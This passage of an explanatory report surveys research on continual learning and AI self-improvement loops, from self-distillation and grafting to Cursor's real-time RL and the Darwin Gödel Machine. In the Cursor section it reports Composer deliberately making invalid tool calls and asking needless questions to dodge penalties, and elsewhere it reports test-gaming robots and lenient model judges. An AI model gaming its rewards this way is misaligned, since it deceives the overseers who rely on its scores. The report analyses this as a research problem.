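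This is a good sign, but two languages are a very short sequence. Hope also did well as an ordinary language model. A version with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a transformer. However, these scores provide little evidence about continual learning, and the transformer was still better at finding specific information in a text. It scored 67.3% on one such test, compared with 41.9% for Hope.

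Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use a more ordinary network. Attention normally compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which becomes slow in long documents. Their model looks back only 8,000 tokens and stores the rest in its weights. It reads 1,000 tokens at a time, measures how badly it predicted them and takes one step of gradient descent:

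Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (gradient of the loss on batch i)

Wᵢ stands for the weights after batch i, and η is the learning rate. A document of 128,000 tokens changes the weights about 128 times. Only feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each one is paired with a fixed layer to preserve knowledge from pretraining.

Updating an ordinary model's weights on each document helps only slightly, because the model wasn't trained to benefit from such updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore simulate the updates during training and choose starting weights that give a low loss after the model has learned from each document. Similar ideas go back decades. At 3 billion parameters, the resulting model predicted text slightly better than a full-attention transformer at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed the longest inputs 2.7 times as fast.

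The savings come from compression, which loses details. When Tandon and colleagues hid a number in 128,000 tokens of text, a model with full attention found it 86% of the time and their model found it 5% of the time. People also forget such details after reading a long book, but a company may need a model to remember an account number. Training is also 3.4 times slower than usual on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the pretraining.

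These experiments start each document with the same weights, so they don't show whether a model that has read a thousand documents still retains information from the first. If SSI's unreleased model updates its weights as it reads, as rumoured, the main question is whether it forgets earlier documents.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

RL seems to cause much less forgetting than supervised finetuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method, because settings that improve the new task more often also cause more forgetting. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on older ones. Supervised finetuning reached similar scores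 on the new task only by losing older abilities.

Their explanation is that RL moves the model's behaviour less. They measure the movement with the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, p and q, over the possible answers y:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y)/q(y))

The KL divergence between two sets of probabilities is zero when they are identical. Suppose a question has two right answers, and a model gives the first with a probability of 60%, the second with 20% and wrong answers with 20%. RL that rewards any right answer can remove the wrong ones and keep the ratio between the right ones, which gives 75% and 25%. The KL divergence of the new model from the old one is then 0.22. If a textbook always gives the second answer, supervised finetuning on it pushes that answer's probability towards 100%, and the divergence approaches 1.61. Both methods produce a model that is right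 every time, but the divergence is about seven times as large with supervised finetuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends up at the perfect solution closest to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. They then tested whether this distance predicts forgetting, using an image-recognition network small enough for many experiments. The KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot, whichever training method they used, and 71% for language models. The size of the weight changes explained only 34 to 58% in the small network, which suggests that the classic penalties often limit the wrong quantity.

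An experiment on the small network gives stronger evidence than a correlation would. The researchers could work out which perfect solution was closest to the original network, and they used it to label examples for supervised finetuning. The network trained on those examples forgot even less than one trained with RL. So RL has no special protection against forgetting. It forgets little because it trains on the model's own answers (on-policy training), which keeps the model close to where it started.

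Staying close to the original model also limits what RL can teach. A model that has never read about an earthquake will rarely guess which regions it hit, so RL has almost nothing to reward. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why moving further from the original model on a new task harms performance on old ones, or whether their law holds for frontier models.

### Learning from a better-informed copy

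On-policy distillation normally needs a stronger model as the teacher. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the same model as both student and teacher, but gives the teacher a worked example in its prompt. The student attempts the task without the example. At each step of that attempt, the teacher assigns probabilities to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards these. After enough practice, the student should be able to do what the teacher could do, without needing the example.

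This depends on in-context learning. In a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 42% of the tasks alone and all of them when given an example. The teacher stayed fairly close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised finetuning. By the reasoning in *RL's Razor*, learning from it should cause less forgetting.

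Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a model could learn new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which it had never seen. After further training on the articles themselves, the model answered only 9% of questions completely correctly. Supervised finetuning on questions and answers raised this to 80%, and self-distillation raised it to 89%. The gap between these two methods was wider on indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, where supervised finetuning scored 80% and self-distillation 98%. The self-distilled model seems to have connected the new facts to the rest of its knowledge instead of memorizing particular answers.

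They also taught one model three skills in sequence: tool use, chemistry questions and medical reasoning. With supervised finetuning, each skill faded once training on the next began. With self-distillation, the model kept all three skills and most of its older abilities. In a separate test, a reasoning model was trained on medical answers that contained no reasoning. After supervised finetuning, it reasoned less and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation on the same data raised accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%.

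Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much compute as supervised finetuning and four times as long. The student also learns odd patterns, such as beginning an answer with "Based on the text" when it was given no text. On chemistry, self-distillation did worse than supervised finetuning at 3 billion parameters, because a model that small learns little from an example. It did four points better at 7 billion parameters and seven points better at 14 billion.

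In a later paper, *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on a sequence of tasks with a related method called SDPO forgot more than those trained with ordinary RL, and sometimes collapsed. SDPO's teacher is given feedback such as error messages instead of worked examples (*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, 2026). Since the teacher is a version of the student, a quirk in one can pass to the other and grow with each round. Training a model on its own answers is therefore not enough to protect it, because the feedback also has to be reliable. Wang and colleagues also found that the model's responses drifted further under SDPO, which fits the KL explanation.

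### An alternative that trains an earlier version

Wu and colleagues question whether a model needs to practise on its own answers. They first tried merging, which means finetuning a model in the usual way and then moving the original weights only part of the way towards the finetuned weights. Merging improved both new and old abilities and removed self-distillation's advantage over supervised finetuning.

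Their full method, grafting, trains an earlier version of the model and transfers the change:

new weights = finished model + λ × (earlier version after training − earlier version before training)

λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the change to apply. Grafting follows from the model with a gate and two experts. The earlier version has had less training on narrow tasks, so learning a new task should interfere less with the weights that support old tasks. An optional last step cancels the small fraction of changes, often 1% or less, that would most affect the model's behaviour on old tasks.

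In one test, a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned 1,125 facts about an invented world. With grafting, it answered 99.5% of the new questions correctly, and its mathematics scores did not fall. Supervised finetuning taught the facts equally well but lowered the mathematics scores. Self-distillation avoided that drop but taught fewer facts. Grafting also trained about ten times faster than self-distillation, which spends roughly 90% of each training step writing answers.

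Small models are a poor test of self-distillation, which was weak at 3 billion parameters in the earlier study. But Wu and colleagues also used a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems that it almost never solved, where both grafting and supervised finetuning with merging did better than self-distillation. This shows that on-policy training isn't necessary. The result is consistent with *RL's Razor*, which had already found that supervised finetuning can forget less than RL when its examples keep the model close to where it started.

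Grafting has practical limits. For one model, the best earlier version came from before the end of pretraining, and outsiders rarely have access to such a version. Wu and colleagues compared results across many values of λ, whereas a model that updates every night would need a good value in advance.

### Longer sequences, larger models and practical skills

All of these experiments used small models, and most of them tested only a few updates in a row.

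| Method or study | Largest language model (parameters) | Longest sequence tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory finetuning | 1.3 billion | 1,000 trivia facts, or 1,824 pieces of documents |
| SEAL | 7 billion | A series of short passages |
| Hope | 8 billion | Two languages, or up to 150 categories of text |
| End-to-end test-time training | 3 billion | One document of 128,000 tokens |
| *RL's Razor* | 3 billion | One new task |
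| Self-distillation | 14 billion | Three skills |
| Grafting | 8 billion | One new task or set of facts |

Tests with only a few updates can miss serious forgetting, because small losses may compound. If each update destroyed 1% of a model's remaining older abilities, a test with three updates would show a loss of about 3%, which is easy to mistake for noise. After 250 nightly updates, only about 8% of those abilities would remain. Real losses may level off instead, but three updates are too few to show whether they do.

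It is also hard to predict what would happen in a frontier model. The largest model in the table is about 350 times smaller than Patel's guess for current ones. Self-distillation improved with size, and *RL's Razor* cites evidence that larger models trained on more data forget less. But Wu and colleagues cite evidence that very long pretraining makes a model's weights more sensitive and harder to finetune, and they found that each later stage of training made the problem worse. Frontier models are larger and have also had far more training, so these effects work against each other.

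The skills in these experiments are also narrow. Answering chemistry questions and choosing the right software tool both have clear right answers and plenty of examples. Learning a job also means noticing which mistakes matter, working out what a particular customer wants and giving up habits that no longer work. None of the experiments comes close to testing whether a model can learn an unfamiliar job over several weeks and still know it a year later. A company that only needs its model to remember a few things until the next day can avoid the risk of forgetting by storing notes and putting them in the prompt.

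## How deployed systems learn after training

Dwarkesh Patel doubts that written notes can adequately replace learning. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to tidy his podcast transcripts, pick clips to post and help him draft essays. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he rates the models five out of ten at these tasks. He found that impressive, but they did not improve, while his human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and adjusting.

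A model improves within a session. After Patel rewrote the first few paragraphs of an essay and told the model what was wrong with its versions, it began to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. He compares writing his preferences into the prompt to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. However good the instructions became, nobody would learn to play that way.

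Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even without further progress, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, though he has since moved his forecasts earlier.

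### Replies to Patel

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that simple finetuning with some RL would probably handle these podcast tasks, and that companies just hadn't made it an easy feature. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what RL does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he considers these differences of degree.

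He also doubted that learning was usually the bottleneck, because models in mid-2025 couldn't match what a software engineer does in three hours, and nobody learns much of a job in that time. This point is weaker now that models are much better at long programming tasks, because a model's failure to learn matters more when it has fewer other weaknesses.

Another commenter, who had helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, expected companies to get by with frequent retraining. They would finetune their models on new data weekly, and eventually daily, and a growing share of that data would come from real work. This approach would be clumsy, but companies might use it until someone found a better one.

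Other writers think the weights may not need to change. *When Memories Get Good* argues that a long context and a good store of memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this approach to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings.

Patel (2025) points out in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies were working hard to build particular skills into their models before release, which would be strange if models could soon learn those skills on the job. This is some evidence that the companies did not expect continual learning soon, but a company with customers to serve might do the same even if it expected continual learning within two years.

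### Notes, retrieval and summaries

S&P Global (2026) found in February 2026 that most AI applications still had fixed weights, although many people believe these applications learn from use. Products mostly retain information by storing text and adding it to later prompts.

The simplest version is a memory file. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads a file called CLAUDE.md, where a user might note which command runs the tests. For larger collections, a retrieval program searches the company's documents or the agent's past work for passages relevant to the current request and adds them to the prompt. A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with code, that an agent loads only when needed. As of September 2026, Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, offered business customers a marketplace for sharing rules and skills within their own companies,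 according to ChangeRadar's *Cursor*.

These methods have advantages over training. A model can learn from a single correction, which takes effect immediately, and a person can read the resulting note and delete it if it is wrong. Sharing a lesson among a thousand copies of a model only requires copying a file.

A conversation takes up more memory on the chip as it gets longer, so in long sessions agents use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary. Patel complains that Claude Code would often undo an optimization he had worked hard on with the model, because the summary left out the reason for making it. He expects summaries to work worse outside programming, where less of the relevant knowledge is already in text.

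Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested whether frontier models that can take notes improve over 30 plays of Earthborne Rangers, a complex and fairly obscure board game. Their scores did not improve and stayed far below those of expert humans. In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the test now bans. A model might spot such a card just by reading the rules carefully, so the scores alone don't show that it learned from earlier games.

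ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* reports more favourable results. Agents work on realistic tasks for a long time with informative feedback, and on average they improve. Their performance follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time, so progress starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off. Learning speed has doubled about every three months across generations of frontier models.

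The two results are compatible because an agent that keeps working on one task can build on its half-finished work, while a player starting a new game has only the lessons from the last one. Every podcast episode is different, so Patel's editors also had to rely on lessons from earlier ones.

### Retraining on what users do

Some companies do update weights after release. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers train LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Amazon's Nova Forge lets companies build private variants of Amazon's models, according to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026).

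For narrow tasks, such as summarizing documents, a company may only need to collect examples, finetune a model, and repeat the process when the data change. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) calls continual learning "essentially solved" for such tasks. Baseten sees little practical difference between ten rounds of training on 100,000 examples each and one round on a million.

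An employee's job is harder because nobody can list all of its tasks beforehand and a manager may give an instruction once and expect the employee to follow it from then on. Baseten sells infrastructure for running specialized models and gives no measurements, but its distinction between this kind of job and one with known tasks is useful. It suggests that Greenblatt could be right about Patel's transcripts and Patel could be right about his editors.

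Of the companies known publicly to update deployed models from use, Cursor has gone furthest. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how it does this with Composer, its programming model. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become much worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Because the cycle is so short, the model trains almost entirely on its own recent behaviour, which reduced forgetting in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues.

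In tests that compared versions on real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor had earlier used the method on Tab, its autocomplete model. Cursor reports that a new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these figures imply that users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total, with a fifth fewer interruptions.

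Cursor's loop is continual learning by most definitions, but not the kind Patel asked for. All users share one model, which learns what they want on average. Each update takes billions of tokens, whereas a human editor can learn from one remark. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions for particular organizations. Patel predicted in 2025 that a broken early version of continual learning would appear well before one that learns like a person. Cursor's loop fits the first half of that prediction, although "broken" is harsh because the loop measurably helps.

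### Eight methods compared

Researchers usually test each method of updating a model on tasks that suit that method. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods on the same sequences of tasks. They mostly used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with its reasoning mode off.

| Method | What it changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
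| GEPA | Prompt | Repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score best |
| ACE | Prompt | Adds, keeps or deletes entries in a written playbook |
| SFT | All weights | Ordinary supervised finetuning |
| SDFT | All weights | Self-distillation, with the model from the previous stage as the teacher |
| GRPO | All weights | RL that favours answers scoring above the average for the same question |
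| SDPO | All weights | Trains on pairs of the model's own better and worse answers |
| Cartridges | A small added memory | Compresses the material into a trained block that precedes the prompt |
| In-place TTT | Some weights | Adjusts weights while reading an input, then resets them |

This form of SDFT uses an older version of the model as the teacher, mainly to keep the new model from changing too much. Unlike the teacher in the self-distillation described in the last section, it is not given a worked example.

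**New domains.** The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then about biology, with 500 examples of each. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when it rewrote the prompt for biology. This forgetting was mild, because the weights never changed and a developer who had saved the finance prompt could restore it. The test also gave no marks for a right answer in the wrong format, so a prompt written for biology could ruin the finance score without removing any knowledge. Cartridges and In-place TTT forgot less than the prompt methods but did not steadily learn the new tasks.

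Harrington and colleagues used copies of Wikipedia from four dates between November 2025 and February 2026 to test whether a model could learn facts that had changed and keep those that hadn't. GEPA did best on changed facts, scoring 0.24 out of 1 in the last period, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. It also had an advantage because it chose its prompts by their scores on changed facts. GRPO gained 6.2 points in the second period, the most of any method that trains the weights, and kept the unchanged facts intact. But its average gain was only 1.6 points, which is less than one question on a 50-question test. SDFT seemed to cause real forgetting, as its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

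Most of that damage disappeared once the data was cleaned. Many Wikipedia edits only change formatting or reorder a list, and some of the questions had no single right answer. For example, the only accepted answer for São Paulo's twin city was Buenos Aires, though a city can have many twins. On the cleaned test, SFT and SDFT neither learned the changed facts nor harmed the others. SDPO rose to 0.22 in the last period, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, and GRPO reached about the same level. The original finding that self-distillation corrupts old facts is therefore doubtful, but the cleaned test still supports the finding that it barely learns new ones.

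In a test of gradual drift, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Before training, it was right about half the time. With SDFT, its accuracy on years it hadn't yet trained on rose to about 62%, and with Cartridges it stayed at 55 to 58% on both past and future years. With GEPA, ACE and GRPO, it got worse at predicting future years. Share prices move mostly for reasons that aren't in the report, so RL often rewards lucky guesses, and a method that changes the model slowly has less opportunity to learn from them. But each year had only 50 test reports, so 62% accuracy on one year means 31 right answers, compared with about 25 from guessing.

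In a test of accumulated state, an agent carried out chains of steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email, where each step depended on earlier ones. The test covered only two methods. A playbook written by ACE raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised finetuning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success from zero to 40% on the same chains, but only to 6.7% on ten-step chains. The smaller model learned from a stronger agent's successful attempts, so its gain is weak evidence on whether an agent can learn from its own experience.

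Harrington and colleagues conclude that no method handles every kind of change, and that prompts alone are not enough in most cases. The first conclusion is well supported. The second is less convincing as a reply to people who would rely on notes, because those people have frontier models in mind, and a small model with its reasoning off is likely to use a long playbook badly. The comparison also leaves out retrieval, which would let a product look up what changed on Wikipedia last month.

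### Why a model for each user is hard

The hardware requirement is the easiest obstacle to estimate. In the July comparison, training on one batch of 500 examples took up to an hour on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Doing that every night for a million users would take up to 8 million chip-hours a day, enough to keep about 330,000 chips busy around the clock. Frontier models are far larger. Composer 2.5, a later Cursor model, has 1.04 trillion parameters, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Even at one byte per parameter, each user's private copy would take up about a terabyte. Separate copies also waste computing power, because a chip can process many users' requests together only if they share the same weights.

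LoRA removes most of the storage problem but weakens learning. Transformer compares the memory an adapter needs to that of a short phone video, and all users can share the large model underneath. Baseten argues that continual learning also gets harder the more a model already knows, because every update might break something unrelated. It therefore expects thousands of specialized models instead of one general one. This is plausible, but Baseten would profit from such a future, and nobody has measured how much harder continual learning gets.

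The privacy case also rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. A company can keep one customer's notes in a separate file and delete them on request. If it trains a shared model on those notes, the model might repeat a trade secret to a competitor, and removing one customer's influence from the weights is much harder than deleting a file. Private adapters would prevent most leaks between customers, but they would also prevent copies from pooling what they learn, which Patel finds so promising.

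Frequent updates also make safety testing harder, because pre-release tests rely on people using the same model that was tested. A model updated every five hours could go through about 1,750 versions a year, and updating a million private models every night would produce 365 million. Only automatic tests can keep up with that, and they catch only the problems that someone thought to test for. Cursor has run such tests on one fast-changing model, but nobody has published results for millions of models.

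The best evidence is for drift in behaviour. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor found that Composer had learned to cheat in two ways. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer began making invalid calls deliberately to avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. This would have sharply reduced the rate of edits, but Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and corrected the reward.

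The company argues that real users make cheating easier to catch, because a model that games the reward annoys people trying to get work done. This argument holds for a model that stops writing code, but it is weaker for one that learns to flatter, since users may reward flattery.

Finetuning can also change behaviour that developers didn't intend to change. AI Engineer cites an October 2023 experiment in which Qi and colleagues finetuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model on harmless data, and both became more likely to give harmful answers. A company therefore can't assume a model is still safe just because its new training data were harmless. The models are old and each went through only one round of finetuning, so the experiment doesn't show how far behaviour would drift after hundreds of rounds.

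### Frontier models by the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no frontier company appears to have announced a released model that keeps learning by changing its own weights. The rumour about SSI concerned an unreleased model. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 27 November 2026) still described language models as normally trained and then frozen.

Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, thinks people may one day see new research by Jiajun Fan and colleagues as a turning point. Their model can choose which of its 27 billion parameters to adjust. In the test he describes, they gave it a broken version of itself and it repaired the fault, and larger models did this better. The repair had a known target, the model as it was before the damage, while an employee learning a new job has no comparable target.

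## Experiments in which AI systems improve AI methods or themselves

An AI system has no known target when it tries to surpass its previous best performance, so it needs another way to tell improvements from mistakes. Most published experiments use an automatic score.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, and sorts them by what the system improves. About three quarters of the papers appeared in 2026.

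| What improves | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour after release, including answers, instructions and the code around the model | 393 | Darwin Gödel Machine |
| The policy, meaning the weights that determine how the model acts | 340 | Absolute Zero |
| The evaluator that scores the results | 318 | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
| The research process | 139 | AlphaEvolve |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

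The survey also classifies systems by how much people remain involved. In some systems, a person approves every change. In others, an automatic score determines which changes are kept, and people check the outcome before anyone uses it. A fully closed loop has no human review. Nearly all the papers describe systems with an automatic score and some human checking. The counts are rough, because they depend on the search terms and on keyword rules that one person corrected.

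An AI system can improve AI methods without recursively improving itself. A faster training program makes the next model cheaper to train, but it doesn't make anyone better at writing training programs. Recursive self-improvement also requires the system to get better at making the next improvement, and few experiments test whether this happens.

### Propose, test and keep the best

Most of these systems use some version of the same algorithm:

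1. A language model reads the current best version and its score, then proposes a change.
2. A computer runs the changed version.
3. An evaluator scores the result.
4. If the score is better, the new version replaces the old one. Otherwise the system discards it.
5. The system repeats this until it runs out of time or money.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, one of the simplest examples, gives an agent the training program for a small language model and leaves it to experiment overnight (Karpathy, 2026). The agent edits the program, trains a model for five minutes, and keeps or discards the edit. That allows about twelve experiments an hour (techntrek, 2026). The agent may edit only the training file. If it could also edit the evaluation code, the easiest way to get a better score would be to change how the code calculates it.

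The score is the model's loss in bits per byte, so lower is better. Suppose the current program scores 0.998. The agent raises the learning rate, trains for five minutes and gets 0.9965, so it keeps the change. But *AutoScientists* (2026) reports that scores on this task vary by about 0.001 when the same program starts from different random weights. An improvement of 0.0015 could easily be luck, so the agent should repeat the run before building on it.

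Luck is a bigger problem than it may seem, because the algorithm keeps the best of many noisy scores. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what would happen if no proposal were any better than the original. The second version tested would have a 1/2 chance of getting the best score so far, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. After N proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is

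1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

This comes to 4.2 for 99 proposals. Even without any real progress, the final score would beat the first by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, on average. The calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes that the errors are independent, but it means that a steadily rising graph of accepted changes is weak evidence of real progress.

The nine-agent team in *AutoScientists* passes this test easily. In 75 experiments over about six hours, it found seven improvements and lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.978. Luck would typically account for only about 0.0024 of that drop, and the team checked each improvement with several random starts.

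Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 useful changes, which together made a larger model train 11% faster. This is more convincing than a speedup on the model the agent used to choose the changes. But the agent didn't become a better researcher during the run, because the model proposing the experiments kept the same weights and at most had more results to read by the end.

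Testing is essential because models often judge their own proposals poorly. On one benchmark in the survey, instructions written by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 points, while instructions written by language models brought no measurable gain. In another experiment, models criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds without any outside check. Their changes shrank each round and were 55% smaller by the end. Adding a single outside check in the third round was enough to make the changes larger again.

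In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank formal proof checkers as the most reliable check, followed by running the code, models that act as judges, and a model's confidence in its own answer. They observe that systems improve more when the check is more reliable, though they did not measure this.

Even a program can be a bad evaluator. The audit by Chen and colleagues describes a robotics experiment in which a robot had to reach inside a sphere around a target but learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. The system kept accepting new skills that passed its tests, but after 123 rounds it had never completed the task its developers wanted.

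A system called A-Evolve-Training detected this kind of problem. It worked for several weeks without human help, running all the post-training (the training that follows pretraining) for a model with 30 billion parameters. It came 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against the top human entry's 0.87. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its leaderboard score didn't move, so it began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. However, the system needed the leaderboard to discover its mistake, and using the leaderboard during the run makes the final ranking a less independent test. Its developers do not present it as evidence of recursive self-improvement.

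### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training Gemini

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) applied the propose-and-test algorithm to Google's own software. A person supplies the instructions, a starting program and an evaluator (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). Gemini models then propose new code. AlphaEvolve keeps a varied collection of good programs instead of only the best one, so it is less likely to get stuck refining one idea.

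According to Google DeepMind's announcement of *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A kernel is a small program that performs one basic operation many times. A 23% speedup reduces a kernel's running time by 19%, so to save 1% of the total, this kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

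AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. It sped up one implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention, by up to 32.5%. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

The kernel completes a loop, since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and the kernel reduces the compute needed to train Gemini. But the effect on the next round is tiny. If Google used the saved 1% of compute for a larger run, the Chinchilla scaling law implies that the reducible part of the loss would fall by about 0.2%, which is unlikely to make Gemini noticeably better at finding kernels. AlphaEvolve may well improve as Google releases better models, but almost all of that improvement will come from other work on Gemini.

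A year later, Google DeepMind's update on *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described many more uses, ranging from physics to power grids. AlphaEvolve can work on any problem whose solutions are programs that a computer can score, so it is well suited to making training faster. It would be much harder to use for finding what Sutskever thinks is missing, because nobody has a way to score that automatically.

### Self-play without human tasks

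AlphaEvolve and autoresearch don't change the weights of the model that makes the proposals, but self-play and SEAL do. In self-play, a model makes up problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. SEAL trains a model to write its own study notes.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses one model both to write problems and to solve them. Suppose the model writes a program that reverses a list and adds the first two numbers, and chooses [1, 2, 3] as the input. A computer runs the program and gets 5, which gives the model a problem with a known answer. The model might have to predict the output from the program and the input, or find an input that gives 5. In a third kind of problem, it sees several inputs and outputs and has to write the program. The computer rejects proposed programs that fail to run, are unsafe or give different results each time.

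People don't have to write any problems or answers. The name "zero data" is still slightly misleading, because the model was already pretrained on human text and code. The method improves how the model reasons with what it has already learned, but training on programs, such as one that adds up lists, can't give it knowledge of subjects like chemistry.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues find that self-play works very well when a program can check the answers, as in formal theorem proving. In a related method, R-Zero, one copy of a model learns to set problems that another can only just solve, so the problems get harder as the solver improves. Self-play is closer to recursion than AlphaEvolve is, because training also changes the part of the system that proposes new problems. But people still design the learning algorithm and the check, and neither changes during training.

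Self-play is also unstable. One study in the survey found that it collapses unless developers control which problems enter training and keep the score tied to a reliable outside check. The model that sets the problems tends to settle on a narrow range of problems that earn rewards, leaving the solver less and less to learn. In a related experiment on RL for programming, performance rose and then fell, sometimes almost to zero, even though the tests gave correct scores.

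When no program can check the answers, the system may have to use a model to judge them. The audit describes a self-play experiment in which the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94% while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, so adding a second judge would have given only limited protection.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

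Training a model is expensive, so many researchers keep the weights fixed and improve the harness, the code around a model that controls its prompts, tools and memory. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes instead of requiring proof that they are beneficial.

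The system starts with an agent made of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a simple harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own tests, suggests a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, then on fifty more if it does well enough, and tests the strongest agents on 200.

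The archive also keeps weak agents, as long as they can still edit code, because a weak agent may have a stronger descendant. Two of the best agent's ancestors, for example, scored worse than their own parents.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were practical ones that a human engineer might make, such as having agents view particular lines instead of whole files, or make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

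Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench tasks to choose the agents, so the 50% partly reflects selection for those tasks. Other tests show that much of the gain was real. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. The agent from the Polyglot run gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original's 20%. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19% with the original harness and 59.5% with the improved one, so a better harness can remain useful when a developer replaces the model.

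The model's weights limit how much these changes can achieve, because a harness can help a model use its abilities but can't supply knowledge or reasoning that the model lacks. The original harness was also deliberately simple, so there were many easy improvements to find. A run took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

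Zhang and colleagues argue that editing one's own code is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. To test this, they ran a version of the experiment in which the original agent made all the edits. The edited agents improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is good evidence that letting the editor change helped over the whole run. It doesn't show that a later agent was a better editor than an earlier one, because by then the editors in the two versions were working on different agents, and some agents may be easier to improve than others.

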